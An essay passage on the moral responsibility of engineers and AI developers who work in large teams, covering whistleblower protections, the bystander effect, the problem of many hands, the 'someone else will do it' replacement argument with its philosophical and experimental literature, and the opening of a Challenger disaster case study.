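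SB 53's whistleblower protection has a large gap because it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This describes much of a safety team, but probably not a researcher who works on pretraining. Risk-aware researchers who do capabilities work, for whom protection matters most, may therefore have to rely on weaker general laws. The restriction could also give them one more reason to think speaking up is the safety team's job.

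The other gap is that SB 53 protects only disclosures to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. METR is none of these, so the law might not have protected what Korbak told METR, even if his account is correct in every detail.

Political pressure can also help protect employees who speak up. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers at the company. But neither such a letter nor a statute can make colleagues friendly again or make another employer willing to hire someone with a reputation for causing trouble.

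### Where the comparison with bystanders fails

Darley and Latané distinguish between intervening directly, such as by breaking up a fight, and reporting an emergency to someone who can deal with it. The bystander research applies best to engineers when they only need to report a specific hazard to people in charge who don't know about it and would act if they did. An engineer who discovers that a safety test was faulty is in this position. The research applies less well to someone who merely believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Executives already know about that risk, and Anthropic has put it in its share prospectus, so one more employee telling them about it adds little.

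A bystander also hasn't caused the emergency. The student who sat trembling in her room had done nothing to the man on the intercom, and at worst she failed to help him. Ruth keeps quiet at the design review, then goes back to her desk and tunes the burner. The presence of 39 colleagues who could also object may help explain her silence, but it doesn't explain the tuning, which she does herself.

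Resigning would end Ruth's part in the harm, but it wouldn't necessarily protect anyone. In the intercom experiment, one person could get the victim all the help he needed by opening a door. But if Ruth leaves the heater team, her manager can assign the burner to somebody else. To stop the project by resigning, she would probably need many others to leave with her.

This reverses the incentives in the volunteer's dilemma. In that dilemma, the more confident Ruth is that her colleagues will act, the less reason she has to act herself. But if it takes twenty resignations to stop the heater, she has little reason to resign when she expects to be alone, and much more when she thinks nineteen others are about to. A group of engineers could therefore be good at reporting hazards, which takes only one willing person, and still be unable to stop work that most of them think is too dangerous.

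## Divided work and the problem of many hands

Unlike bystanders, the forty people on Ruth's heater team make the thing that causes the harm, but each makes only part of it. Ruth tunes the burner, another engineer designs a casing that keeps out drafts, and someone in marketing writes that the heater suits small bedrooms. A person who did all three jobs could hardly miss the danger, but each job looks like ordinary work when a different person does it.

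### How dividing a job changes what people notice

Bandura relies on a 1973 analysis by the social psychologist Herbert Kelman when he argues that routine draws people's attention away from the purpose of their work. Kelman wanted to explain how people come to take part in massacres that an authority has approved, and he called one of the processes routinization. Once an organization has broken a job into standard steps, people have fewer decisions to make, so moral questions come up less often. The steps also give them something else to think about, such as whether the paperwork is correct. People in each department see the other departments carrying on as normal and assume that the whole operation must be in order.

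A gas chamber guard who strapped down prisoners' legs said, "I never pulled the trigger. I wasn't the executioner." Bandura thinks prisons have to divide executions in this way to get anyone to do them. The division of labor let the guard give a true description of his own part that left out the death. It can't have worked by keeping him ignorant, because he knew the prisoner would die.

Ruth can do the same by saying that she works on burners, but there may also be things she doesn't know, such as how tightly the casing seals. Her managers could fix that by showing her the whole design. That wouldn't have helped the guard, who already knew what his work was for.

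Organizations also divide responsibility by making decisions in groups. "When everyone is responsible, no one really feels responsible," Bandura writes. In 1975, he, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson published an experiment on this. Participants supervised people who were solving problems, and had ten occasions to punish poor performance with electric shocks of varying strength. The shocks never reached anyone. Some supervisors chose the strength individually, while others set it jointly. The researchers also described the problem solvers in humane, neutral or animal-like terms, and varied whether punishment seemed to improve their performance.

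Supervisors chose stronger shocks when the group shared responsibility, and also when the researchers had described the problem solvers as animal-like. Punishment was much harsher when both conditions were present. Supervisors who were personally responsible for the shocks were reluctant to punish people described in humane terms, even when punishment reliably worked. When punishment usually failed, supervisors rapidly increased the shocks they gave to people described as animal-like. Bandura attributes this to supervisors taking the failure as further proof that these people deserved the shocks.

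The researchers also recorded what the supervisors thought about punishing people. Those who were personally responsible for punishing people described in humane terms rarely made excuses, and all of them disapproved of punishment. Those who shared responsibility for punishing people described as animal-like often justified it. Supervisors who made excuses also gave stronger shocks than those who disapproved. The study comes closer to testing Bandura's theory than experiments that record only conduct, but it doesn't establish that the excuses caused the harshness, because someone who has just given strong shocks has more to excuse.

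The supervisors made a decision together rather than each doing part of a job. They all knew what a shock was and helped choose its strength. The experiment is therefore good evidence about committees, but weaker evidence about whether an engineer who builds one component stops thinking about the whole product. Milgram's participants who only read out the words were closer to that engineer's position.

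### When nobody feels responsible and when nobody is

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, in an article about the many officials who contribute to a government policy. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were that programmers treat bugs as inevitable, that people blame the computer, and that software companies claim ownership of their programs while denying liability for them.

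Divided work can create two problems. Sometimes several people are responsible but none of them feels responsible. At other times nobody meets the conditions for blame, perhaps because nobody could have known about the danger.

If all forty engineers read the carbon monoxide report and each assumed someone else would deal with it, the gap in responsibility is only psychological. All forty knew about the danger and could have said something, though some could have done more than others.

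Now suppose the burner team knows that its settings produce carbon monoxide in a closed space, but has good reason to believe that every casing has a vent. The casing team has good reason to believe that the burner gives off almost no carbon monoxide, so it removes the vent to save heat. Neither team was careless, and the heater kills people only because the two decisions combine. The online note *The many-hands and many-causes problems* uses the term "problem of many causes" for harm that results from a combination of factors nobody anticipated.

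The same thing can happen when several companies contribute to an AI system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the business that finally uses the system may not know about a risk: a supplier may know about the risk but keep it confidential, a supplier may not realize that it has created one, or the risk may appear only when different suppliers' technologies interact. The supplier is clearly to blame in the first case, but blame is harder to assign in the third because each supplier may have had nothing to disclose.

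A committee can approve a product that every member thinks is unsafe, a problem the philosopher Philip Pettit has analyzed. Suppose Ruth's heater is safe only if the burner stays clean as it ages, the vent can't be blocked and the alarm works. Three engineers vote on each condition separately.

| | Burner stays clean | Vent can't be blocked | Alarm works | Heater is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
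| Second engineer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third engineer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each safeguard passes by two votes to one, so the chair concludes that the heater is safe. If he had asked the engineers whether the heater was safe, they would all have said no. Afterwards, each can truthfully say that they thought it was dangerous and that the committee followed its rules. They are not blameless, though, because any of them could have raised the danger before the meeting ended.

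Harm that seems to be nobody's fault can often be traced to how someone organized the work. If nobody tested the burner inside the casing, somebody still decided how the company would test its heaters, and it is careless to sell a gas heater without testing the complete product. The harm is blameless only if the company took sensible precautions and still could not have foreseen the danger.

Sometimes a particular person is at fault but nobody can find out who. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that companies in AI supply chains often keep poor records, which makes failures hard to trace and lets each company plausibly blame another. Better records would solve this problem, but they wouldn't help in cases where no individual is at fault.

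A researcher who believed beforehand that there was a substantial chance of an AI catastrophe would find it hard to claim ignorance after one, even if she had not foreseen how it would happen. If no one at her company felt responsible, the gap would mostly be in how they felt rather than in whether they were responsible, unless the researchers lacked any real power to change the outcome.

### Holding people responsible anyway

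Thompson argues that people should be judged individually. Officials remain responsible for what they did, even if many others contributed, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. This works well for the forty engineers who all read the report. It doesn't help when none of them could have known, and it can seem inadequate when a thousand people were each slightly careless and together caused a disaster. Each person may deserve only a little blame, and the total doesn't obviously match the harm.

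A simpler rule is to blame whoever is in charge. This gives executives a reason to ask awkward questions, but it can punish a director for something subordinates hid, and it gives everyone below the director an excuse. Tricia Griffin, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the ethics of AI developers, tries to avoid giving them that excuse in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*. She would make companies or their chief executives legally responsible, but would still expect developers to account for their own choices.

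Pettit argues that a company can itself be responsible because it can form judgments and act on them. Its judgments can differ from those of every member, as the committee's votes illustrate. Blaming the company therefore reduces the gap in responsibility when no individual deserves the blame. One objection is that a company has no conscience and can't go to prison. A fine takes money from its shareholders, who may know less about the heater than Ruth does.

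In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for the wrongs and harms others do if they intentionally take part in them. He discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crewman made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. Kutz still holds each crewman accountable because each intended to do his part in the raid. On this view, Ruth could be accountable for the deaths because she joined in making the heater, whether or not her own contribution changed anything.

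Kutz's view seems to best fit people who choose a project knowing what it is. Its weakness is that accountability depends on how one describes the project. The crews over Dresden set out to burn a city, whereas Ruth set out to warm people's flats. If she is accountable for the heater's side effects because she joined the project, the cook in the company canteen seems accountable too. A defender could reply that the cook answers for much less, but then accountability depends on closeness to the harm rather than on joining. The same difficulty arises at AI companies, where a safety researcher may think she joined an effort to make AI safe, while a critic thinks she joined an effort to build something dangerous.

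Responsibilities can also be settled before anything goes wrong. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing them according to what each party contributes, knows, controls and can prevent. This would have helped the burner and casing teams, because someone would have had to check how the parts worked together. But if a company names a responsible person without giving them the power to stop anything, it has only decided in advance whom to blame.

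### Where developers think their responsibility ends

Developers often pass responsibility to users. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. All six said that it was useful to take ethics into account but that their own development practices didn't do so. Most worried about harm and had taken some steps to prevent it, but they thought that staying safe was ultimately up to the user. They also thought users would gain little from technical details. One said that the workers who used his company's system in paper mills "don't really know what happens inside the system" and didn't need to. It is hard to see how those workers could be responsible for errors they had no means of recognizing.

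For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, government and business. The practitioners also assigned responsibility to those above them: the law, their employers and their clients, who decided what to build. One trusted the company's ethical motto but couldn't remember what its letters stood for. They then assigned responsibility to users and to the machines themselves, which could behave unpredictably after release.

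The developers kept some responsibility for themselves because only they understood the technology. One said a developer always has someone who says "what to do, not how to do it". Another said accountability never came up with clients, who didn't know enough about AI to ask. The clients therefore had most of the authority but lacked the developers' knowledge. Unless the two groups talk to each other, nobody who understands a danger has the power to act on it.

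Widder and Nafus found that developers who worked closer to a product's final use expected to have more control over harm. People who built general-purpose tools saw misuse as a general problem with AI and hardly connected it with their own work. But those nearer the customer also passed responsibility on. The technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defense clients was glad that program managers dealt with the clients, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". A researcher on military AI worried more about statistical bias in weapons than about whom his customers would aim them at.

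One developer in the same study did see what her work was for. A client had asked her team for what it called "object tracking". When she looked through the training videos, she saw garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night. The system would have recorded their breaks as idle time. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only person who inspected the videos. This is a single case, but it suggests that dividing work can keep people from seeing things that would trouble them.

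Developers may also have more power than they admit. For her thesis, Griffin interviewed 40 of them from around the world in 2022. Seventeen said they could pause a project or withdraw a component to investigate possible harm, thirteen said they could only take the matter to a manager, seven said they couldn't intervene, and three weren't asked. These answers don't show how many would use the power, but they make it hard to describe developers as mere instruments of their employers. Griffin told Maastricht University that "the plausible deniability of only having contributed a small piece" makes it easier for them to go along with things. Those who object can resign or become whistleblowers, but some do a bad job on purpose or claim that an unethical request is technically impossible.

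*Excuses, excuses* (2025) compares what developers have told researchers with the excuses that Thompson and Nissenbaum discuss. It finds evidence that developers feel responsible for more than their official role but lack a professional community that would examine their choices. The psychological gap is only partial, since many developers feel some responsibility but don't know how to act on it.

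Companies sometimes respond by creating ethics checklists and ethics teams, which can turn ethics into another specialized job. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) had three company teams and a group of activists, 16 people in all, play a card game about how AI products could go wrong. Interviews afterwards showed that people's willingness to raise a concern at work depended on who had power over them and on whether the concern seemed to be in "scope". The game broadened the discussion, but the researchers thought it was unlikely to change any products. Likewise, a fairness checklist can make fairness easier to discuss but leave no place to ask whether the company should build the product at all.

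In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied an organization with a dedicated responsible AI (RAI) team. Between April and November 2023, they spent about 22 hours watching meetings and working sessions. The team had written templates and offered coaching, but data scientists mostly ignored them. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Another group filled in the templates afterwards to show clients it had complied.

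Nahar and colleagues then tested whether more vivid stories would make a difference. They used AI to write stories in which a practitioner's own product caused severe and surprising harm. In one, a maintenance system keeps delaying repairs to an accessibility elevator because hardly anyone uses it, until the elevator traps the disabled employee who depends on it. In a test with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long looking for harms as those who read more ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. This suggests that much of the earlier indifference came from not picturing anyone getting hurt, which fits the division-of-labor explanation. But the researchers measured what people thought about during a session, and engineers who think hard about a harm may still build the same product.

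The interviews by Vakkuri, Orr and Davis, Widder and Nafus, and Griffin took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they describe an earlier industry. More recent work still builds on them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), for example, cites Widder and Nafus on modular work.

Most of this research also concerns bias, privacy or misuse by customers. A developer who worries about a biased translation can reasonably hope that the next company will fix it. It makes less sense to leave a catastrophic risk to the next company if the danger comes from the model's own abilities, which that company may be unable to remove. A researcher who works on pretraining can't easily compare himself to someone who builds pipe-making equipment, but he could still divide the work another way by saying that the safety team is responsible.

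### Delegating work to AI agents

Developers now also divide their work with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. *No One to Blame* (2026) warns that when agents create other agents, the chain of accountability grows faster than anyone can trace it. A machine-learning engineer quoted in the paper described how a developer might think: "I am just using someone else's component."

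Agents could make it harder for developers to see what their work is for. The developer who discovered the garment workers found them by looking through the videos herself. If an agent had prepared the data, perhaps nobody would have watched the videos. But delegation could also have the opposite effect. If Ruth directs agents that design the burner, the casing and the leaflet, one person is again in charge of all three, and she has less excuse for missing what happens when they are combined.

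There is some evidence about how responsible people feel when they work with AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, April 2026) reports four studies in which people read about a two-member team at a bank that made a mistake with loans. One member was a person whose partner was either another person or an AI system, and the story did not indicate which of them had caused the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 100 (all the first member's). In some versions they imagined being the first member, and in others they judged an employee.

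| Study | Participants | Whom they judged | Human's share with an AI partner | Human's share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Themselves | 48 | 41 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | An employee | 65 | 51 |
| 2, minor harm | | An employee | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | 296 | Themselves | 59 | 48 |
| 4, own role | 601 in both versions | Themselves | 56 | 45 |
| 4, observer | | An employee | 64 | 55 |

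People consistently gave the human more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI rather than a colleague, even when they were judging themselves. They seem to have found it harder to shift blame onto an AI than onto a colleague, although Nissenbaum had worried that people would use computers as scapegoats.

Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as having less freedom to decide. In the second study, having an AI partner raised the human's share of responsibility by 12.2 points, and differences in perceived freedom statistically accounted for 5.3 of those points. But participants rated freedom after assigning responsibility, so they may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. The third study found no sign that a threat to people's self-worth explained the effect, and the fourth found no sign that their beliefs about the AI's mind explained it.

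The scale measures how people divide responsibility, not how much of it they feel. Someone who takes 59% of a very small responsibility may feel less responsible than someone who takes 48% of a large one. In the first study, people with an AI partner still gave themselves slightly less than half. They were also imagining a mistake, and people who have made one may have stronger reasons to blame the machine.

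The bank's team had only two members, so when one was an AI, the participants had just one person to blame. An engineer at a large AI company who delegates work to agents also has a manager, a safety team and hundreds of colleagues. She may think it absurd to blame the agent but still think that one of these people should have caught the problem.

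## "If I don't do it, someone else will"

An engineer who accepts that she shares responsibility for a product can still argue that her own part in it makes no difference because someone else would do the same work. This is called the replacement argument. Ruth, for example, could say that if she stopped tuning the burner, the company would find someone else to tune it, and the same customers would die.

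*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) collects examples from politics and business. In 2016, British members of parliament proposed suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia after allegations that it had used British weapons for war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then a government minister, replied that Britain would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled" by countries with fewer scruples. AI companies often say much the same about their competitors. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped conceal Enron's losses and went to prison, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it."

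Fastow believed that he was replaceable but didn't think this excused him. To see whether he was right, it helps to write the argument out:

1. If I don't do this work, someone else will.
2. So my taking part doesn't change the outcome.
3. So I do no wrong by taking part.

Each inference needs an extra assumption. The outcome stays the same only if my replacement is just as good and my leaving changes nothing else. Even then, I am blameless only if an act has to make the outcome worse to be wrong.

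### What changes when someone leaves

Replacements are rarely perfect. Suppose an engineer makes a project go 1% faster than it would if her job were empty, and her replacement is 80% as good. The replacement then adds 0.8%, so her leaving slows the project by 0.2%. This delays a five-year project by nearly four days. If the product will kill 500 people a year until the company withdraws it on a fixed date, the delay saves about five lives.

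Her real effect could be larger. If few people have her skills, the job may stay empty for months, and in that time the project loses the full 1%. Whoever takes it probably leaves a similar job elsewhere, so another company has a gap to fill. But if a hundred equally able people have applied for her job, her leaving may change almost nothing. A salary far above the usual rate suggests she is hard to replace, since the company would otherwise have little reason to pay it.

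The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in a 1975 paper, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't.

Glover replies that the scientist's choice has other effects. If he refuses, he can look for more useful research, which the next candidate might not have bothered to do. His refusal may influence colleagues who respect him, whereas a candidate who fails to get the job will only complain about the job market. He can also campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite.

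Influence can build on itself in what Glover calls a spiral, as when people abandon a currency because others are abandoning it. If each engineer who quits causes an average of half a further resignation, one departure eventually becomes two in total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), and the 0.2% becomes 0.4%. But it is hard to predict whether a spiral will start. Glover says a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell might matter a great deal, but admits that most people attract much less attention.

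The engineer might also take a job that opposes the project, for example with a safety regulator. Suppose she would slow the project by 0.5% there. The regulator could have hired someone else too, so she has to account for its next-best candidate, just as she accounts for her replacement at the harmful job. If that candidate is also 80% as good as she is, she contributes only an extra 0.1%. Adding this to the 0.2% from leaving the harmful job makes the total 0.3%.

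Imperfect replacement can also be a reason to stay. If Ruth's replacement would care less about carbon monoxide, more customers might die after she left. Johnson relied on this kind of claim to defend arms sales, but Falk and colleagues think it is often just an excuse. Glover imagines a scientist who takes the weapons job planning to work as slowly as he can without getting fired. This could do some good, but Glover warns that someone who lies constantly at work may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

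### Effects too small to notice

The engineer could accept the 0.2% figure and say it is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later the bandits come back with moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every plate. Each plate holds 100 beans, so the villagers end up as hungry as they were the week before, but each bandit goes home believing he has harmed no one because nobody can notice the loss of one bean.

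Glover concludes that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act counts as a fraction of that harm rather than zero. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

Derek Parfit argued for a similar conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one case, each of many torturers presses a button that slightly increases the pain of many victims. No victim can feel the difference that any one torturer makes, but together the torturers cause terrible suffering. If only noticeable effects counted, none of them would be doing anything wrong, which Parfit thought absurd.

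Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we shouldn't ignore such effects but finds Parfit's arguments for this "highly questionable". One of these arguments is that pain can become less bad by an amount too small to notice. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, writing in New Statesman, also calls Parfit's solution contentious. Part of the difficulty is whether harms to different people add up at all.

Engineers can mostly avoid this dispute about imperceptible pain, because death doesn't come in degrees. A small contribution to a lethal hazard usually means a small chance of causing a death, and an engineer who ignores that chance because it is small makes a mistake about risk.

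The bean example also doesn't apply to someone whose effect is zero. Glover contrasts it with an election, where one more vote for a candidate who is already thousands ahead doesn't change the result even slightly. If the weapons scientist has a perfect substitute, and his refusal would have no side effects, his participation doesn't add even a small amount of harm.

### Can an act be wrong if it changes nothing?

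Glover rejects a common reply to the replacement argument, "What if everyone did that?" He relies on the philosopher David Lyons's point that the answer depends on how we describe what everyone is doing. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But the weapons scientist is taking a job that an equally good scientist would otherwise take, and if everyone did *that*, there would be no more weapons than before.

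Parfit gave another reply in *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither man shortens the victim's life, because the other would have killed him anyway. Parfit argued that each man still acts wrongly because the two of them together harm the victim. If so, replaceable engineers can act wrongly by making a dangerous product together, even if no single engineer makes a difference.

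*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) describes an objection by Ben Eggleston. He thought this reply committed Parfit to treating mere participation as morally important, which conflicted with Parfit's reasons for rejecting another view. Christopher Kutz would presumably agree that participation matters morally, since he held the bomber crews over Dresden accountable for joining in the raid.

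Parfit later withdrew the reply himself. In an unpublished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he still holds that tiny effects on many people count, but says that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. He explains the gunmen's guilt by what each had reason to believe:

- If neither knew about the other, each was attempting murder.
- If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because this made the other more likely to shoot.
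- If there was no agreement but some chance that the other man would hold his fire, each should have held his own, since this couldn't make things worse and might have saved a life.

If each man is certain that the other will shoot, Parfit asks why they shoot, because some motives may still deserve blame.

This version is less damaging to the replacement argument than the one in the book, but it still limits the argument severely. Engineers are seldom certain what their colleagues will do, and by joining a project they may encourage others to join. But they usually have something to lose by refusing, and Parfit recognizes that in such cases a person who refuses alone can make the outcome slightly worse. A faint chance that others will refuse too gives Ruth a good reason to speak against the burner, which may lead to an awkward afternoon, but a weaker reason to give up her income.

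### The best defense

We accept the same reasoning when people do good. Suppose two surgeons can perform a routine operation, but only one of them can perform a rare one that another patient needs at the same hour. She should do the rare operation and leave the routine one to her colleague, since the first patient will live either way. If it matters here that someone else would do the work, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also matter when the work is harmful.

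Glover accepts the replacement argument when side effects don't count against it. He describes an obscure scientist with a large family, little money and almost no chance of finding other work. If this man turns down a weapons job, nobody will notice, his children will be poorer, and the army will get the same weapons.

Many people would still say that he should refuse to take part. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark in his Nobel lecture that the lie may even rule the world, but not with his help. Glover objects that the refusal may harm someone else. He discusses Bernard Williams's story of a traveler who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives and can save nineteen of them by shooting one himself. If the traveler refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. Glover thinks we can admire the character of someone who can't bring himself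 to shoot, while still believing that he chose wrongly.

This is a serious defense, but it applies to more than weapons research. Glover himself points out that there will always be someone willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer. Most people are more certain that taking those jobs is wrong than that only outcomes matter, so they can reasonably reject the assumption about outcomes. Someone who keeps the assumption has to rely on side effects to explain why being a torturer is wrong, and those might not always be bad enough.

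The defense is most convincing as an argument against pointless sacrifice. It can show that Ruth has no duty to resign if her resignation would achieve nothing. It doesn't follow that she has no responsibility for the burner she tuned, or that she can stop looking for ways to make it safer, such as refusing to sign a misleading test report.

### Measuring responsibility for a shared outcome

A contribution is pivotal if the outcome would not have happened without it. If only pivotal contributions counted as causes, some outcomes would have no cause. When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single vote is pivotal, yet the voters elected him.

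In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure responsibility by how far a contribution is from being pivotal. If k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make it pivotal, the degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), or 0 if the contribution wasn't a cause.

In the 11–0 vote, five voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before any one of the remaining supporters could reverse the result. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, k is 0 and each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of responsibility of 1.

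Another of their examples is close to the replacement argument. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown. Suzy's throw would be pivotal if only one thing changed and Billy didn't throw.

| Contribution | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| One of six winning votes in a 6–5 vote | 0 | 1 |
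| Suzy's throw, with Billy as a backup | 1 | 1/2 |
| One vote in an 11–0 win | 5 | 1/6 |
| One vote in a 1,001–0 win | 500 | 1/501 |

The scores don't add up to a fixed total. The six winners' scores in the close vote add up to six, while the eleven unanimous voters' scores add up to less than two. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that the measure doesn't behave like a probability, even though it always lies between 0 and 1.

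On this measure, having a replacement reduces a person's responsibility but never eliminates it. If one equally good engineer is waiting to take over from Ruth, she is in Suzy's position and scores 1/2. If nine are waiting, and any of them would do the job, all nine would have to drop out before she became pivotal, so she scores 1/10.

That is a sensible description of how much the outcome depended on her, but a strange way to assign guilt. A torturer doesn't become less guilty when more people apply for the job. Chockler and Halpern would agree, because their measure deliberately leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, which they consider necessary for moral judgments.

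They also define a degree of blame, which takes account of what a person knew. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because that was the responsibility he could expect to bear when he fired. An engineer who doesn't know whether her component will turn out to be the critical one is in much the same position.

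### Eight people and eight mice

Falk and colleagues tested whether people do more harm when their own choice is less likely to determine the outcome. The 252 participants in Bonn, mostly students, watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber and then chose between receiving €10 and sparing a healthy young mouse.

In one condition, each participant decided alone whether to have one mouse killed for €10, and 46.0% took the money. In the other, participants made the same choice in groups of eight, without knowing what the others were doing. Anyone who chose to kill received €10, and if even one person did so, all eight of the group's mice died. In the groups, 58.6% of participants took the money, and every mouse in every group died.

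The mice were left over from a breeding program for animal experiments, and the laboratory would otherwise have gassed all of them. Participants learned this only afterwards, so it can't have affected their choices.

The researchers explain the result with a simple model. Let the €10 be worth 1 to a participant, let c be the moral cost to her of the mice's deaths, and let p be the probability that she is pivotal, meaning that the seven others all spare the mice. If she takes the money, the mice certainly die, and she ends up with 1 − c. If she refuses, they die anyway with probability 1 − p, so she can expect −(1 − p)c. Taking the money is at least as good for her when

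1 − c ≥ −(1 − p)c, which simplifies to c ≤ 1/p.

Someone who decides alone is certain to be pivotal (p = 1), so she kills only if the deaths bother her no more than losing €10 would. If she thinks she has a one-in-four chance of being pivotal, she kills as long as the deaths bother her no more than losing €40 would.

Participants' answers fit this pattern. The less likely they thought they were to be pivotal, the more often they took the money (a correlation of −0.54). But 17.9% of those who were certain they weren't pivotal still refused, apparently because they didn't want to take part whatever the outcome.

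Falk and colleagues used participants' choices and beliefs to estimate that the deaths of eight mice troubled them about as much as losing €71 would, and that only 8.9% would have killed eight mice if the decision had been theirs alone. These estimates assume that people's concern for the mice was unrelated to their beliefs about whether their own choice would decide the outcome. That assumption would be false if some participants adjusted their beliefs to suit their choice.

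The researchers repeated the experiment, but this time people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Among those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% in groups of eight where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation of €120. When the groups played again after learning that their donation was gone, 70.8% kept the money, while the share hardly changed among people who decided alone.

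In a third version, 240 people in groups of eight chose one after another and could see what the others had done. Overall, 72.1% took the €10. Once someone in the group had destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who chose later took the money. Only two of the 30 groups donated anything.

These results don't show that participants were deceiving themselves. A participant who refused after the donation was gone would have lost €10 and helped no child. In the first round of the simultaneous charity game, participants greatly overestimated their chance of being pivotal, which was about 0.2%, so they weren't exaggerating how powerless they were. Falk and colleagues paid 87 outsiders to predict the same chance accurately, and the outsiders' average guess was close to that of the participants, who stood to gain from a convenient answer.

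The experiments show how the replacement argument can become self-fulfilling. When someone kills a mouse because others probably will, the others have one more reason to think the same way. According to the model, people who care little about the mice start the process, and those who care somewhat more then join in. With enough experience, nearly everyone who judges by outcomes alone would end up taking the money. They would have been happier with the result if they could all have committed to refusing.

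The comparison with jobs is imperfect. In the mouse experiment, one person's refusal did not cause anyone else to step in, and one person was enough to cause all of the harm. An employer has to replace an engineer who refuses, and most engineering projects need many people.

### When the excuse stops working

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied replacement more directly by asking whether people are readier to do something selfish when another participant will do it if they refuse, as a competitor might in a market. In their working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), they reported that people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else would otherwise do so, but only when no social norm classified the act as immoral.

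In the more cautious journal version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) write only that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the effect of the excuse. The mouse experiment doesn't contradict this. Its participants can hardly have shared a firm norm against needless killing, since 46% of those who decided alone gassed a mouse for €10, even though most people disapprove of such killing.

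If norms do have this effect, the replacement argument will be most persuasive in new and disputed kinds of work. Accountants will have little sympathy for a colleague who forges invoices on the grounds that the next accountant would too, but engineers are more likely to find the argument reasonable when a colleague uses it to justify work on a disputed technology.

### Sincere, partly true and self-serving

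Suppose Ruth says that the company would replace her within a month, and she is both sincere and right. She still hasn't asked how good the replacement would be, whether two friends on the team would leave with her, or whether she could do more for the customers at a company that makes carbon monoxide alarms. She also presents herself as hard to replace at her salary review, when she tells her manager that nobody else understands the valve.

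Her argument is sincere, since she isn't lying to anyone about the burner, and partly true, since the company would go on making heaters without her. It is also self-serving, because she stopped investigating as soon as she had an answer that let her keep her job. Her belief can be a form of moral disengagement and still be true. If she had kept investigating, she might have found that her leaving would change very little.

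## What engineering failures and engineering education show

Ruth is an invented engineer, so nobody can dispute what she was thinking. Investigators have to use testimony, emails and court records to work out what real engineers were thinking, usually after people have died. The people in the four cases below differed a good deal in how much they knew, and moral disengagement explains some cases much better than others.

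### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but the cold had stiffened them.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, heard the afternoon before the launch that the temperature might fall to 18°F. In the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F and hot gas had got past a seal. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F.

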